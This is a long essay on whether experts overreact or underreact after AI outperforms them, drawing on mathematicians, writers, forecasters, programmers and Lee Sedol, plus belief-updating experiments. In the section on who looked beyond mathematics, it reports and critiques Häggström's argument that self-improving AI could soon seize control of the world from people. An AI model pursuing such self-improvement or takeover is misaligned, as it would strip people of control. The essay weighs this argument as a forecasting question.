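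Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman replied that people had first said AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest mathematics but would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI similarly complained that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now without asking where it is heading.

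Tsimerman's argument is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that AI will never do something, since AI went from olympiad gold to its first famous research problem in only ten months. But he refers to "people" as a group, and a shift in the group's standards doesn't show that any one person's standard changed. A mathematician who has always thought theory-building the heart of the subject, for example, hasn't changed standards. The barriers AI has already passed also don't show when it will pass the next one. Burnham thought the evidence fitted both an AI that hits a ceiling before theory-building and one that doesn't.

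Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the congress, and many were optimistic about their own work. They most often described using AI to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who paid $200 a month for OpenAI's coding tool and used AI more aggressively than anyone else interviewed, still wanted it to work on his ideas rather than replace them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that people feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves results. Most of those interviewed had found AI useful and had not yet been outperformed by it, which may be why their forecasts resemble Deng's.

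On 5 October, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, described the responses he had seen from mathematicians as generally positive and encouraging. OpenAI released its 700 results the next day. By December, djbinder described most mathematicians as shocked and disoriented. The two observers have different outlooks, so comparing their accounts can't show how far opinion moved. Mathematicians may also have been shocked without changing their forecasts.

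### Was understanding always the aim?

Some people deny that AI overtook mathematicians at all. Four days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that OpenAI had produced an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. For most of history nobody could produce a long logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. In their view, a solution needs both, and even an AI that supplied both would not have finished mathematics, because mathematicians also invent concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas and train their successors.

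The best evidence that this isn't reclassification is that mathematicians expressed similar views earlier. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' work was finding ways for people to understand mathematics. He had learned this from an early success, when he proved so many theorems about structures called foliations, and explained the ideas behind them so poorly, that other mathematicians abandoned the area. The Clay Mathematics Institute says it wants a proof for Navier–Stokes because a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. De Toffoli had also written with John Burgess in 2022 about how the two notions of proof relate.

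The standard is also strict for human work. De Toffoli and Duede treat an inspiring argument with incomplete proofs as a roadblock too, which would presumably count against a rival draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote that draft of more than 900 pages without AI, and he says it still has problems.

Some evidence points the other way. After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede granted in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that formal proofs are widely regarded as a gold standard, but suggested that the flood of machine-made ones might lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal. If machine-checkable proof was the gold standard until machines began producing it in bulk, then the standard has changed.

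The profession's rewards also fit badly with the claim that understanding was the aim. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, sides with Thurston but recalls announcing his own best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that by claiming the credit he removed anyone's incentive to write it up. Litt likewise observes that the system rewards people for producing papers, proving theorems and resolving conjectures.

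Tao's lecture offers the most convincing way to reconcile the two. Mathematicians have always had several goals, he said, but did not need to rank them because the goals were aligned. Whoever solved a hard problem usually understood something new. Now one goal can come at the expense of another. A mathematician who puts understanding first today may be stating a preference she never had to state before. Saying that AI has not solved the Riemann hypothesis goes further, and a fair test is whether the same critic would say so if a person had produced the same 17 million lines after working alone for thirty years.

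Mathematicians may also gain the understanding that is now missing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had already unpacked the weaker result that OpenAI released that month. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, perhaps at once. If they do, the objection that AI has produced only an answer will no longer hold, but the broader point about what else mathematicians do will remain. That point is about what mathematics is for, not what AI will be able to do or when, so it would be a mistake to count De Toffoli and Duede among those whose forecasts didn't change.

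### Who looked beyond mathematics?

Most mathematicians who reacted to the Riemann proof wrote about their profession. Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. He infers that producing proofs may stop being the bottleneck in a mathematician's job.

Häggström considers all that "small potatoes". The proof frightens him because it suggests that little time is left before superintelligent AI. AI has leapt ahead in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, and he argues that ability in these fields has much in common with the ability to do AI research. The best systems may therefore be able to start improving themselves within months, which could lead to machines taking control of the world from people. He admits that the proof came as a huge surprise, but he had already been writing that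 timelines were very short, so it strengthened his existing view.

He also cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland added that if an AI did prove it, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of anyone's problems.

In the table, a dash marks a missing half of the comparison.

| Mathematician or computer scientist | Earlier view | Event | Later view | Subject |
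|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litt | March 2025: under 25% for top-level AI papers by 2030 | Progress up to August 2026 | Expects one "very soon" | Mathematics |
| Tao | Autumn 2026: Riemann proof perhaps in 2050 | Riemann proof | Digesting it will take time | Mathematics |
| Tsimerman | 2025: paper on extinction scenarios | Progress up to July 2026 | AI soon superhuman at professional mathematics; joins a safety team | Mathematics, risk |
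| Knuth | – | Claude solves his problem | Must revise his opinions | AI, unspecified |
| Buckmaster | – | Navier–Stokes solution | Rapid change, led by young mathematicians | Mathematics |
| Deng | July 2026: AI will help, not replace | Results of autumn 2026 | – | Mathematics |
| Häggström | Timelines already very short | Riemann proof | Self-improving AI possible within months | AGI, risk |
| Sutherland | 2024: an AI that proves Riemann would be alarming | Riemann proof | – | Risk |

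Three of the eight mathematicians took a position on AGI or on the danger from AI. Only Häggström based his on a result that AI had already achieved, and he gives no figure from before or after the proof to show how much it changed his view. Only Litt gave something close to a probability both before and after, and his forecasts were about mathematics, not AGI or the danger from AI.

Häggström's argument still deserves an answer, because if it is right, a mathematician's defeat by AI is far more informative than a translator's. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Häggström's argument requires only that AI be good at AI research, which is largely mathematics and coding. Even if AGI arrives only when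 AI masters the last occupation, an AI that speeds up AI research could bring that date forward before it can do that occupation.

The weaker step in Häggström's argument is from proving theorems to improving AI. Lean can check a model's proof with little computing power and near certainty. Testing a new training method can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, and the result is often unclear. Another reply to Häggström is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than everyone thought. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares concedes this, but adds that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may then be easier than expected too. This is a good reason to be cautious about human judgements of difficulty, but it isn't evidence that such algorithms are within reach.

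Sutherland, like the biologists who forecast a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, may have imagined an AI that could also do many other things. The AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis had a mathematician steering it towards the right starting point. If Sutherland is less alarmed by it than he expected in 2024, that isn't necessarily reclassification, because this AI may be narrower than the system he imagined.

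## How did writers, forecasters, programmers and game players respond?

Mathematicians disagreed about the value of the Riemann proof, but they could use a computer to check whether it was correct. Writers have no such check on the quality of a passage, which depends on what skilled readers think of it. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, those readers were the writers who had competed against the AI.

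### Writers who preferred the machine

For each of the 50 authors, three of the 28 writers wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words. They worked from twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. They had no deadline and earned $75 a passage. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same brief.

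For the second round, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors and trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's prose. They left the passage that everyone was trying to imitate out of the training.

Three writers judged each pair of passages, with the majority deciding, and no writer judged a pair that included their own work. They strongly preferred the human passages in the first round and more narrowly preferred the AI passages in the second, choosing them in 56 of 90 pairs. If the writers had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the evidence that the trained models were better than the writers is decent but not overwhelming. The evidence that training helped is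 much stronger, since GPT-4o won 12% of its pairs when it had only the brief and about five times that share after training.

The 131 ordinary readers who judged the same pairs preferred the AI passages in both rounds (56% in the first, 69% in the second). They agreed with one another little more than chance, whereas the writers agreed fairly well. So in the first round the writers were noticing something that most readers missed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that it was clichés, awkward phrasing and overly ornate language, and that training on an author's books removed them.

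A few weeks later, 21 of the writers gave hour-long interviews. Beforehand, each received 15 pairs of passages in which the AI passage had won. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred it to the writer's own passage, and in the other five, the writer had preferred it to a colleague's. Human passages had won about 158 of the 240 pairs across both rounds, so a writer who took the 15 as typical would have overestimated the AI.

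### What the writers changed their minds about

Chakrabarty and Dhillon sorted the writers' reactions into five kinds, of which *capability reassessment* most clearly shows a revised belief about AI. One fiction writer said the passages read like the work of a competent writer who was "sometimes kind of funny" and understood irony, which she hadn't thought AI could do.

*Expectation violation* is the shock of learning that an expectation was wrong. Another writer felt "pretty horrified" because she had thought she was better at telling AI writing from human writing. She learned something about both AI and herself, but only what she learned about AI should affect a forecast.

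Some writers looked for an explanation in how the models work, which the researchers call *technical sensemaking*. A poet reasoned that a model trained on a huge amount of one author's writing would pick up the patterns that the poet had praised. This explanation fits the results, since the writers had won easily until the models trained on the books. It also limits what the defeat implies about AI in general, because learning to imitate one novelist from her complete works is a narrower achievement than learning to write well without them.

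Writers who responded with *process attribution* accepted the result but pointed to differences in how people and machines work. One said AI could produce something "super polished on the first attempt", whereas he wrote slowly and revised a lot. Another said he had treated the assignment partly as paid labour with limited time. The researchers had set no time limit, but they agree that money may not bring out a writer's best work.

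The fifth reaction, *criteria reframing*, is to question the standard used to judge the writing. One writer thought she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. If so, her choices were weaker evidence of the AI's quality than they appeared.

This could be reclassification, and there is unusually good evidence for checking, because the judges had to explain every choice before they knew which passages came from AI. The writers mostly discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the characters' inner lives, while ordinary readers were the ones who praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. So the writers as a group don't seem to have judged on readability, though this writer may have been right about herself. The researchers published the explanations, so someone could compare each writer's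 reasons with what they later said in the interview.

Several writers went further and placed the value of writing in the process rather than the finished text. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" that AI eliminates. Blind judges can't see how a passage was written, so this standard could not have affected the results. Many writers probably already held a similar view, as Thurston did about mathematics, but nobody recorded what these 21 valued before they learned what they had chosen. They may be right about why people should write, but that is a separate question from how well AI writes.

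The prepared interview questions didn't cover AGI or the danger from AI. The forecasts that came up were about publishing and teaching, and had no dates. One writer thought a publishing house or two might quietly start using AI. Another, who had "never thought a machine would be capable of style", changed his mind about what AI can do but stayed fairly optimistic about his profession. He didn't expect creative writing to be among the jobs that AI eliminates, because readers like a name attached to what they read.

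### Forecasters and the bots

Professional forecasters can't deny that accuracy is part of their work. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. The cup, held by the forecasting website Metaculus, is open to both people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in early July, the site's forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%, and the chance of one winning before 2030 at 95%.

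The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring and was 40th partway through the summer.

A separate contest measures the average gap better. Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams had been equally good, a gap at least that large would have appeared about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 18 in the first quarter of 2025, and their lead later peaked at 20.

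Although the teams tied, some professionals lost to bots individually. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, so the other four of the ten professionals finished below at least four bots. In the spring, professionals had taken nine of the top ten places. The organisers could ask all ten when they expect AGI, but ten people would be far too few to show whether losing affected their answers.

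### How de Neufville changed his mind

De Neufville published *Language Models Still Can't Forecast*, subtitled "All my forecasts are hand produced by humans", on 31 July 2025. When he changed his mind a year later, he wrote that his earlier claim had probably been true at the time. The professionals' 20-point lead in the spring of 2025 supports this. He instead revised his doubt about whether language models were the right tool at all.

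One forecaster had thought that AI systems were poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. He dropped that objection when they began solving important open problems in mathematics, which helped to convince him about their forecasting ability. Applying a belief about AI from one task to another is often a mistake, but it was reasonable here because his doubt had been about a general weakness.

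De Neufville also changed his view of what forecasting involves. He thinks AI still has worse judgement than people because it lacks the feel for how things usually go that people get from living. But he now believes that forecasters often rely on judgement only because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. Some of the writers had come to place more value on the part of their skill that people still do better, but de Neufville came to place less value on it.

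He works with Preseen, so he sees the technology up close but also has a reason to think well of it. He is cautious about the tournaments and compares them to exhibition matches. He had some warning, because in November 2025 he interviewed Toby Shevlane, who builds AI forecasters. Shevlane predicted, roughly correctly, that within a few months it would no longer be clear that systems like his were worse than the professionals.

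### Superforecasters expected to lose early

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters. It uses an adjusted form of the Brier score, which in its simplest version is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

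In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. It also noted that Nate Silver had recently predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity nine months later, slightly sooner than even Cowen had predicted. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* came closer than Silver by simply extrapolating the trend, which gave an estimate of November 2026 and a plausible range from January 2026 to November 2027.

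Superforecasters predicted an earlier date for AI to outperform them than experts or the public did. In a wave of the institute's expert panel published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It argues that many of those who gave early dates had also explained why such a win wouldn't mean much, and that the post left most of this out. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the scoring has to adjust for the difference. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. The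 institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

Good Judgment is right about the word "bullish". Predicting an early date for a test result is different from predicting that AI will soon become the better forecaster. The company has an obvious interest in this distinction, but the superforecasters weren't changing the standard after a defeat, because they made these points before AI caught up, when their own score was still the highest.

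Later results have weakened the objections. In the Metaculus comparison, people and bots did almost equally well on the same new questions, so nobody had to adjust an old human score. A team of bots also kept up for two seasons, which a lucky pass by one system can't explain.

Superforecasters were the group that most readily expected AI to beat them at forecasting, but they were still slow to expect AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. If expecting to be outperformed doesn't lead people to expect faster progress in other fields, actually being outperformed may not either.

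It is also unclear whether AI will clearly outperform human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think much of what happens is unpredictable and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of what is possible. Parity between AI and these forecasters is consistent with their view. If AI later outperforms them by a wide margin, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong about this skill, and a sceptic who relied on the same argument for other skills would have to reconsider.

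### Programmers revised their dates for coding, not AGI

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, improved very fast between late 2025 and early 2026. It is hard to find a programmer who published a predicted date for AGI both before and after this improvement. Two AI researchers published dated forecasts about coding itself before and after it, but both forecast AI for a living and neither was reacting to losing a contest.

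On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model then managed about five hours. Her median for December was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40. On 5 March, after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her numbers already felt much too conservative.

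Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and going from five to 12 takes about 1.3, so more than half of the progress Cotra had expected in a year arrived within two months of her forecast. But the measurement was very rough. The plausible range for the new model was 5.3 to 66 hours, which was compatible with almost no progress or with far more than she had expected from the whole year. Cotra knew this but still revised her view, saying she didn't take the specific number literally.

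The other pair is Daniel Kokotajlo's. His date for fully automated coding moved about 18 months earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists a more personal reason for the change besides the new measurements. Kokotajlo had believed AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

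Being impressed accounts for roughly a third of the 18-month shift. Dividing the required task length by three removes about 1.6 doublings, and Kokotajlo now thinks task length doubles every four months, so the change saves a little over six months. The real figure depends on the rest of the group's model, including any further speeding up of progress. This is a rough estimate of how much one person's impression of one system affected a forecast, which the surveys can't measure. A programmer who had just watched an agent do her job better than she could would have a similar impression, probably a stronger one.

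### Lee Sedol needed more than his own defeat

In February 2016, Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. The program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but Fan was a much weaker player than Lee. Lee became less sure the day before the first game, after Demis Hassabis explained how AlphaGo narrows down its choices. Lee said that the program might be able to imitate human intuition to some extent, and he no longer expected to win by such a large margin.

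He lost 4–1 in March. If he had really had a 90% chance in each game, a result like that would have happened about once in 2,200 matches:

5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045

If Lee Sedol and AlphaGo had been equally strong, he would have had about a 16% chance of losing 4–1. That result was roughly 350 times more likely against an equal opponent than against the weaker one he had expected, which is enough to overturn almost any prior confidence. Yet after the last game Lee said that AlphaGo was not necessarily superior to him and that people could still do more against AI, although they couldn't match its concentration.

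By the time Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he was calling AI an entity that nobody could defeat. Since his own loss to AlphaGo, a later version had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and another had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. His colleagues' defeats may have done as much as his own to convince him. After a single match, he could still think that he had played poorly or that someone else might find a way to win, but the 60 games made both much harder to believe.

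### Hofstadter and Hinton had not lost to anything

Douglas Hofstadter had responded to computer chess by deciding that chess required less thought than he had supposed, and for a while he responded to language models the same way. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, an early large language model, a series of nonsensical questions, including when Egypt had been carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model answered them as if they made sense, and he concluded that its fluency hid a remarkable emptiness.

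A year later, with much better models available, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. Deciding that language did not require thinking would have changed his view of the mind far more than deciding the same about chess. Chess was one example among many in his writing about the mind, but he had always understood thinking as using concepts flexibly, as people do when they talk and make analogies. He could have dismissed the new systems with the argument he had published the previous summer, but he abandoned it.

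Geoffrey Hinton changed his forecast in the same spring. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, so the advance that alarmed him came from the success of his own methods. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he said five to 20 years, without much confidence, and left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

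His main reason was that many copies of the same digital model can each be trained on different data and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their internal settings. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking or writing. He was also struck that large language models store far more facts than any person does, with many fewer connections than a human brain. This suggested to him that their learning method might be better than the brain's.

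If Hinton is right, his argument applies to every occupation, so it is a better reason to forecast AGI sooner than a loss at Go is. But it is doubtful that knowing more means being able to do more. A model can store many facts and still fail at work that a competent office manager does every day, so the argument supports an earlier date more clearly than it supports one as early as five years away.

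Hofstadter, who had first expected AGI to take centuries, ended up with much the same range as Hinton. Neither had lost to a machine at his own work, which shows that a well-placed observer can revise a forecast drastically without being outperformed. None of the defeated experts described here gave AGI dates both before and after losing, so the size of their revisions can't be compared with these two, and the comparison is no evidence that losing has little effect.

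### Why the professions reacted differently

Forecasters and Go players are judged by an agreed score, so those who lose can dispute little except whether the test was fair. Superforecasters argued about the questions in ForecastBench, and Lee argued about whether one match showed who was stronger. Writers have no agreed score, so once they had judged the AI passages better, it was easiest for them to question the purpose of writing.

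What people pay for also matters. Audiences still watch people play Go, and readers may go on wanting a human author, but a government that pays for an estimate of the probability of a war gains nothing from knowing that a person produced it. Good Judgment has responded by offering superforecasters who work with AI, which keeps a role for people only as long as they add accuracy. Forecasters therefore have a financial reason to keep track of how good AI is, while novelists can earn a living for years without doing so.

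The professions also had different amounts of warning. Superforecasters had published forecasts of when AI would outperform them, whereas the writers described a result that many of them hadn't thought possible. That surprise justified a larger change in the writers' views of AI writing than in the forecasters' views of AI forecasting. Unfortunately, nobody asked the writers for a numerical estimate.

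Forecasters face a problem the other groups don't, because AI has caught up with them at the skill they would use to predict when AGI will arrive. While losing to AI at Go doesn't change how much a player can trust her own AGI forecast, a forecaster who loses to an AI system might reasonably ask it for a date and give its answer some weight alongside her own.

It is unclear how much weight AI forecasts deserve, since the contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions and asks how well it does on other kinds, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election. He had already faced this problem that summer, when he asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement was putting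 much of its money and effort into. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander kept hoping, because he thought such a long-range and unusual event was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

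## Do experts overreact to a personal defeat or correct an earlier underreaction?

An expert who has a big change of mind after a defeat might be overreacting, or might be responding late to evidence they had discounted for years. Research on how people learn gives reasons to expect both, since people tend to give too much weight to what happens to them, a form of *salience bias*, and too little to what they only hear about. Alexander underreacted by continuing to hope for a treaty after two AI forecasters had put its chance near zero. A writer who discovers that she preferred a machine's prose overreacts if she decides that every profession is finished.

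### What happens to you counts for more

The cleanest evidence comes from games in which a player's own experience was no more informative than anyone else's. In *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) put 72 Swedish students into sessions of twelve and split each session into groups of four. Each student picked a number from 1 to 7. Everyone in a group earned most if they all picked 7, but anyone who picked a number above the group's lowest lost money by doing so. After each round, the students saw all twelve choices and the computer randomly assigned them to new groups. A student could therefore learn as much for the next round from each person in the other groups as from each person she had just played with.

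But the students behaved as if choices in their own group counted about twice as much. The researchers estimated that a student who weighted everyone equally would have earned about 82 crowns on average instead of 73.

Two further experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the first, 54 people at MIT saw everyone's choices, but only their own partner's last move had a detectable effect on what they did next. Afterwards they recalled the whole room's choices almost as accurately as their own partners' choices, so they had been paying attention to the others. In the second, players had to write down everyone's choices after each round, and the result was the same. Both samples were small, so the other pairs' choices may have had an effect that the analysis missed.

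In the odds arithmetic used earlier, giving evidence double weight means squaring its likelihood ratio. If a defeat has a likelihood ratio of 2, it should move an expert from 20% to 33%, but an expert who gives it double weight would move to 50%.

But the two-to-one ratio could mean that the students gave their own group too much weight or that they gave the other groups too little. Simonsohn and colleagues mention a case that looks like too little weight on others' experience. After Enron and two other large American companies got into serious trouble, workers at other firms hardly changed how much they invested in their own employers' shares.

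Malmendier and Nagel found a similar pattern over whole lifetimes in *Depression Babies*. They used American household surveys going back to the 1960s and calculated stock market returns since each head of household was born. People who had lived through poor returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, even after they controlled for age, income, wealth and the year of the survey. In 2008 the market lost about 36% after inflation. They estimated that a fall that size would cut share ownership by about six percentage points among 30-year-olds, from a base of around 20%, and by about three points among 60-year-olds, for whom one bad year is a smaller part of a lifetime.

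Part of this could be a change in taste for risk rather than in belief. But the version of *Depression Babies* published in 2011 adds that people who had experienced poor returns also expected lower future returns, so beliefs do seem to be involved. Everyone could look up the same market history, so a forecast of next year's returns shouldn't depend on when the forecaster was born.

The study is about living through events rather than being outperformed, so it may be more relevant to differences between generations of AI researchers than to experts who have been beaten. A researcher who entered the field in 1985 remembers decades of unfulfilled promises, while one who started in 2023 has seen only rapid progress. If they weigh history as the investors did, they will give different AGI dates whether or not an AI has outperformed them.

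### Years without a defeat

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students a set of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half had to learn them by clicking buttons and watching what came up, as often as they liked, before choosing a gamble for real money.

In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Of those who read the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who learned them by clicking. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

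The main reason is that the typical student clicked only about 15 times per problem, and 18 of the 25 who sampled the 32-point gamble never saw it pay out. Students who happened to see a rare prize at least as often as the odds implied chose the option offering it 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those who saw it less often.

This fits fairly well with Simonsohn's result. If AI has a 10% chance each year of overtaking a given specialty, about 48% of such specialties (0.9⁷) will still be unbeaten after seven years. Experts who judge the risk by their own record will feel safe for most of that time, and their forecasts may jump once AI beats them. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig list reliance on small samples and recency among the causes of the gap between learning from experience and learning from descriptions. Recency, the extra weight people give to whatever happened last,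 would make the jump larger.

Simonsohn and colleagues point out a weakness in these studies. The students who read the odds knew them exactly, while those who clicked had only a small and often misleading sample, so the two groups differed in what they knew as well as how they learned it. An expert is somewhere in between, because she has her own record and can also read about everyone else's.

### Half as far as they should have gone

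Experiments on AI itself mostly find that people revise their beliefs too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI on three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants could answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time.

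To say what Bayes' rule required, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held her starting belief. So before each task they asked what she would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what she would think if it were wrong. From the answers they derived n₀, roughly the number of earlier results her starting belief was worth. The correct change after result number *t* is then

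change = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone starts at 60% and says that one right answer would take her to 64%. Her n₀ is 9, since 0.4/(9 + 1) = 0.04. If the AI answers correctly and she reports 62%, she has moved half as far as she should.

People's reported beliefs moved about half as much as the formula called for. The main estimate was 0.52 of a point for every point, and other versions of the analysis gave between 0.47 and 0.52.

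The benchmark is based largely on what people said they would do, as was the biosecurity experts' fivefold rise. Biswas and colleagues interpret the shortfall as excessive caution. But people may exaggerate beforehand how much news will change their views, in which case changing them half as much might be about right.

The average includes the 67.3% of cases in which people didn't change their reported belief at all, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data. When people did change it, the slope was 0.949, close to what the formula required. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people are nearly perfect learners once they start learning, because selecting only the changed answers is bound to raise the slope, and an unchanged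 answer may hide a small change that the person didn't report. Still, a beaten expert looks roughly like this from outside, with a belief that stays the same through a run of unremarkable results and then changes a lot after a surprising one.

People may also give less weight to an AI's track record than to a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical runs of successes and failures and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised expectations most when people thought it belonged to a human.

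In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's opinion and asked again. People who had been nearly certain, and whom the AI contradicted, moved further than people who had been unsure. If the AI's opinion carries a fixed likelihood ratio of 3, the opposite should happen, with someone at 5% moving nine points and someone at 50% moving 25. This suggests that the experts who were most certain AI couldn't do their job might change their forecasts most when it does. That isn't clearly a mistake, because, as Kovach and colleagues note, Bayes' rule doesn't require any single answer when people don't know how an AI reaches its opinion.

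### The same jump can be right or wrong

Suppose AI overtakes two of an expert's colleagues in related fields and then overtakes her. Each defeat deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, given the ones before it, and she starts at a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. Here is what happens if she weighs her colleagues' defeats and her own in different ways:

| Weight on colleagues' defeats | Weight on her own | After colleagues lose | After she loses | Jump |
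|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Half | Full | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| Half | Double | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
| Full | Double | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

The expert with the biggest jump ends up exactly where she should be, because her overreaction to her own defeat happened to cancel her earlier failure to react to her colleagues' defeats. The expert in the last row jumps slightly less but overshoots. The expert in the second row makes the same 17-point jump as a perfect reasoner but ends well short of the reasoner's final forecast.

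We can't tell whether an expert overreacted or corrected an earlier underreaction just from how far her forecast moved. We also need to know where it started and what she had already seen by then, and interviews with people who have just lost rarely record either. The experiments give some reason to think that real experts resemble the third row, giving too little weight to other people's defeats and too much to their own, but the two errors may not cancel as neatly as they do there.

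### From one skill to all of them

A forecast about AGI also depends on how far the expert applies a lesson from her own field to others. Biswas and colleagues measured *belief spillover*, which is carrying a belief about AI's ability at one task over to a different task. When a participant finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, she tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracies on the two tasks were unrelated. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

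Biswas and colleagues treat any spillover as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants were dealing with what looked like one system, and real models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. Some of the link may also come from optimists, who rate AI highly at everything. But the spillover rate is high enough to matter. If a translator's confidence that AI can match the best in her profession rose from 40% to 90% after she lost, carrying over 3 points in 10 would add 15 points to her estimate for an unrelated job. Her estimate of the chance that AI will be able to run a company within ten years, for example, would rise from 10% to 25%. To justify that increase, her defeat at translation would have to be three times as likely if AI will be able to run a company by then as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 3).

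People don't always generalize from personal experience in this way. Malmendier and Nagel found that bad years for shares put people off shares but not bonds, and that bad years for bonds put them off bonds but not shares. AI may be different because people think of it as a single mind.

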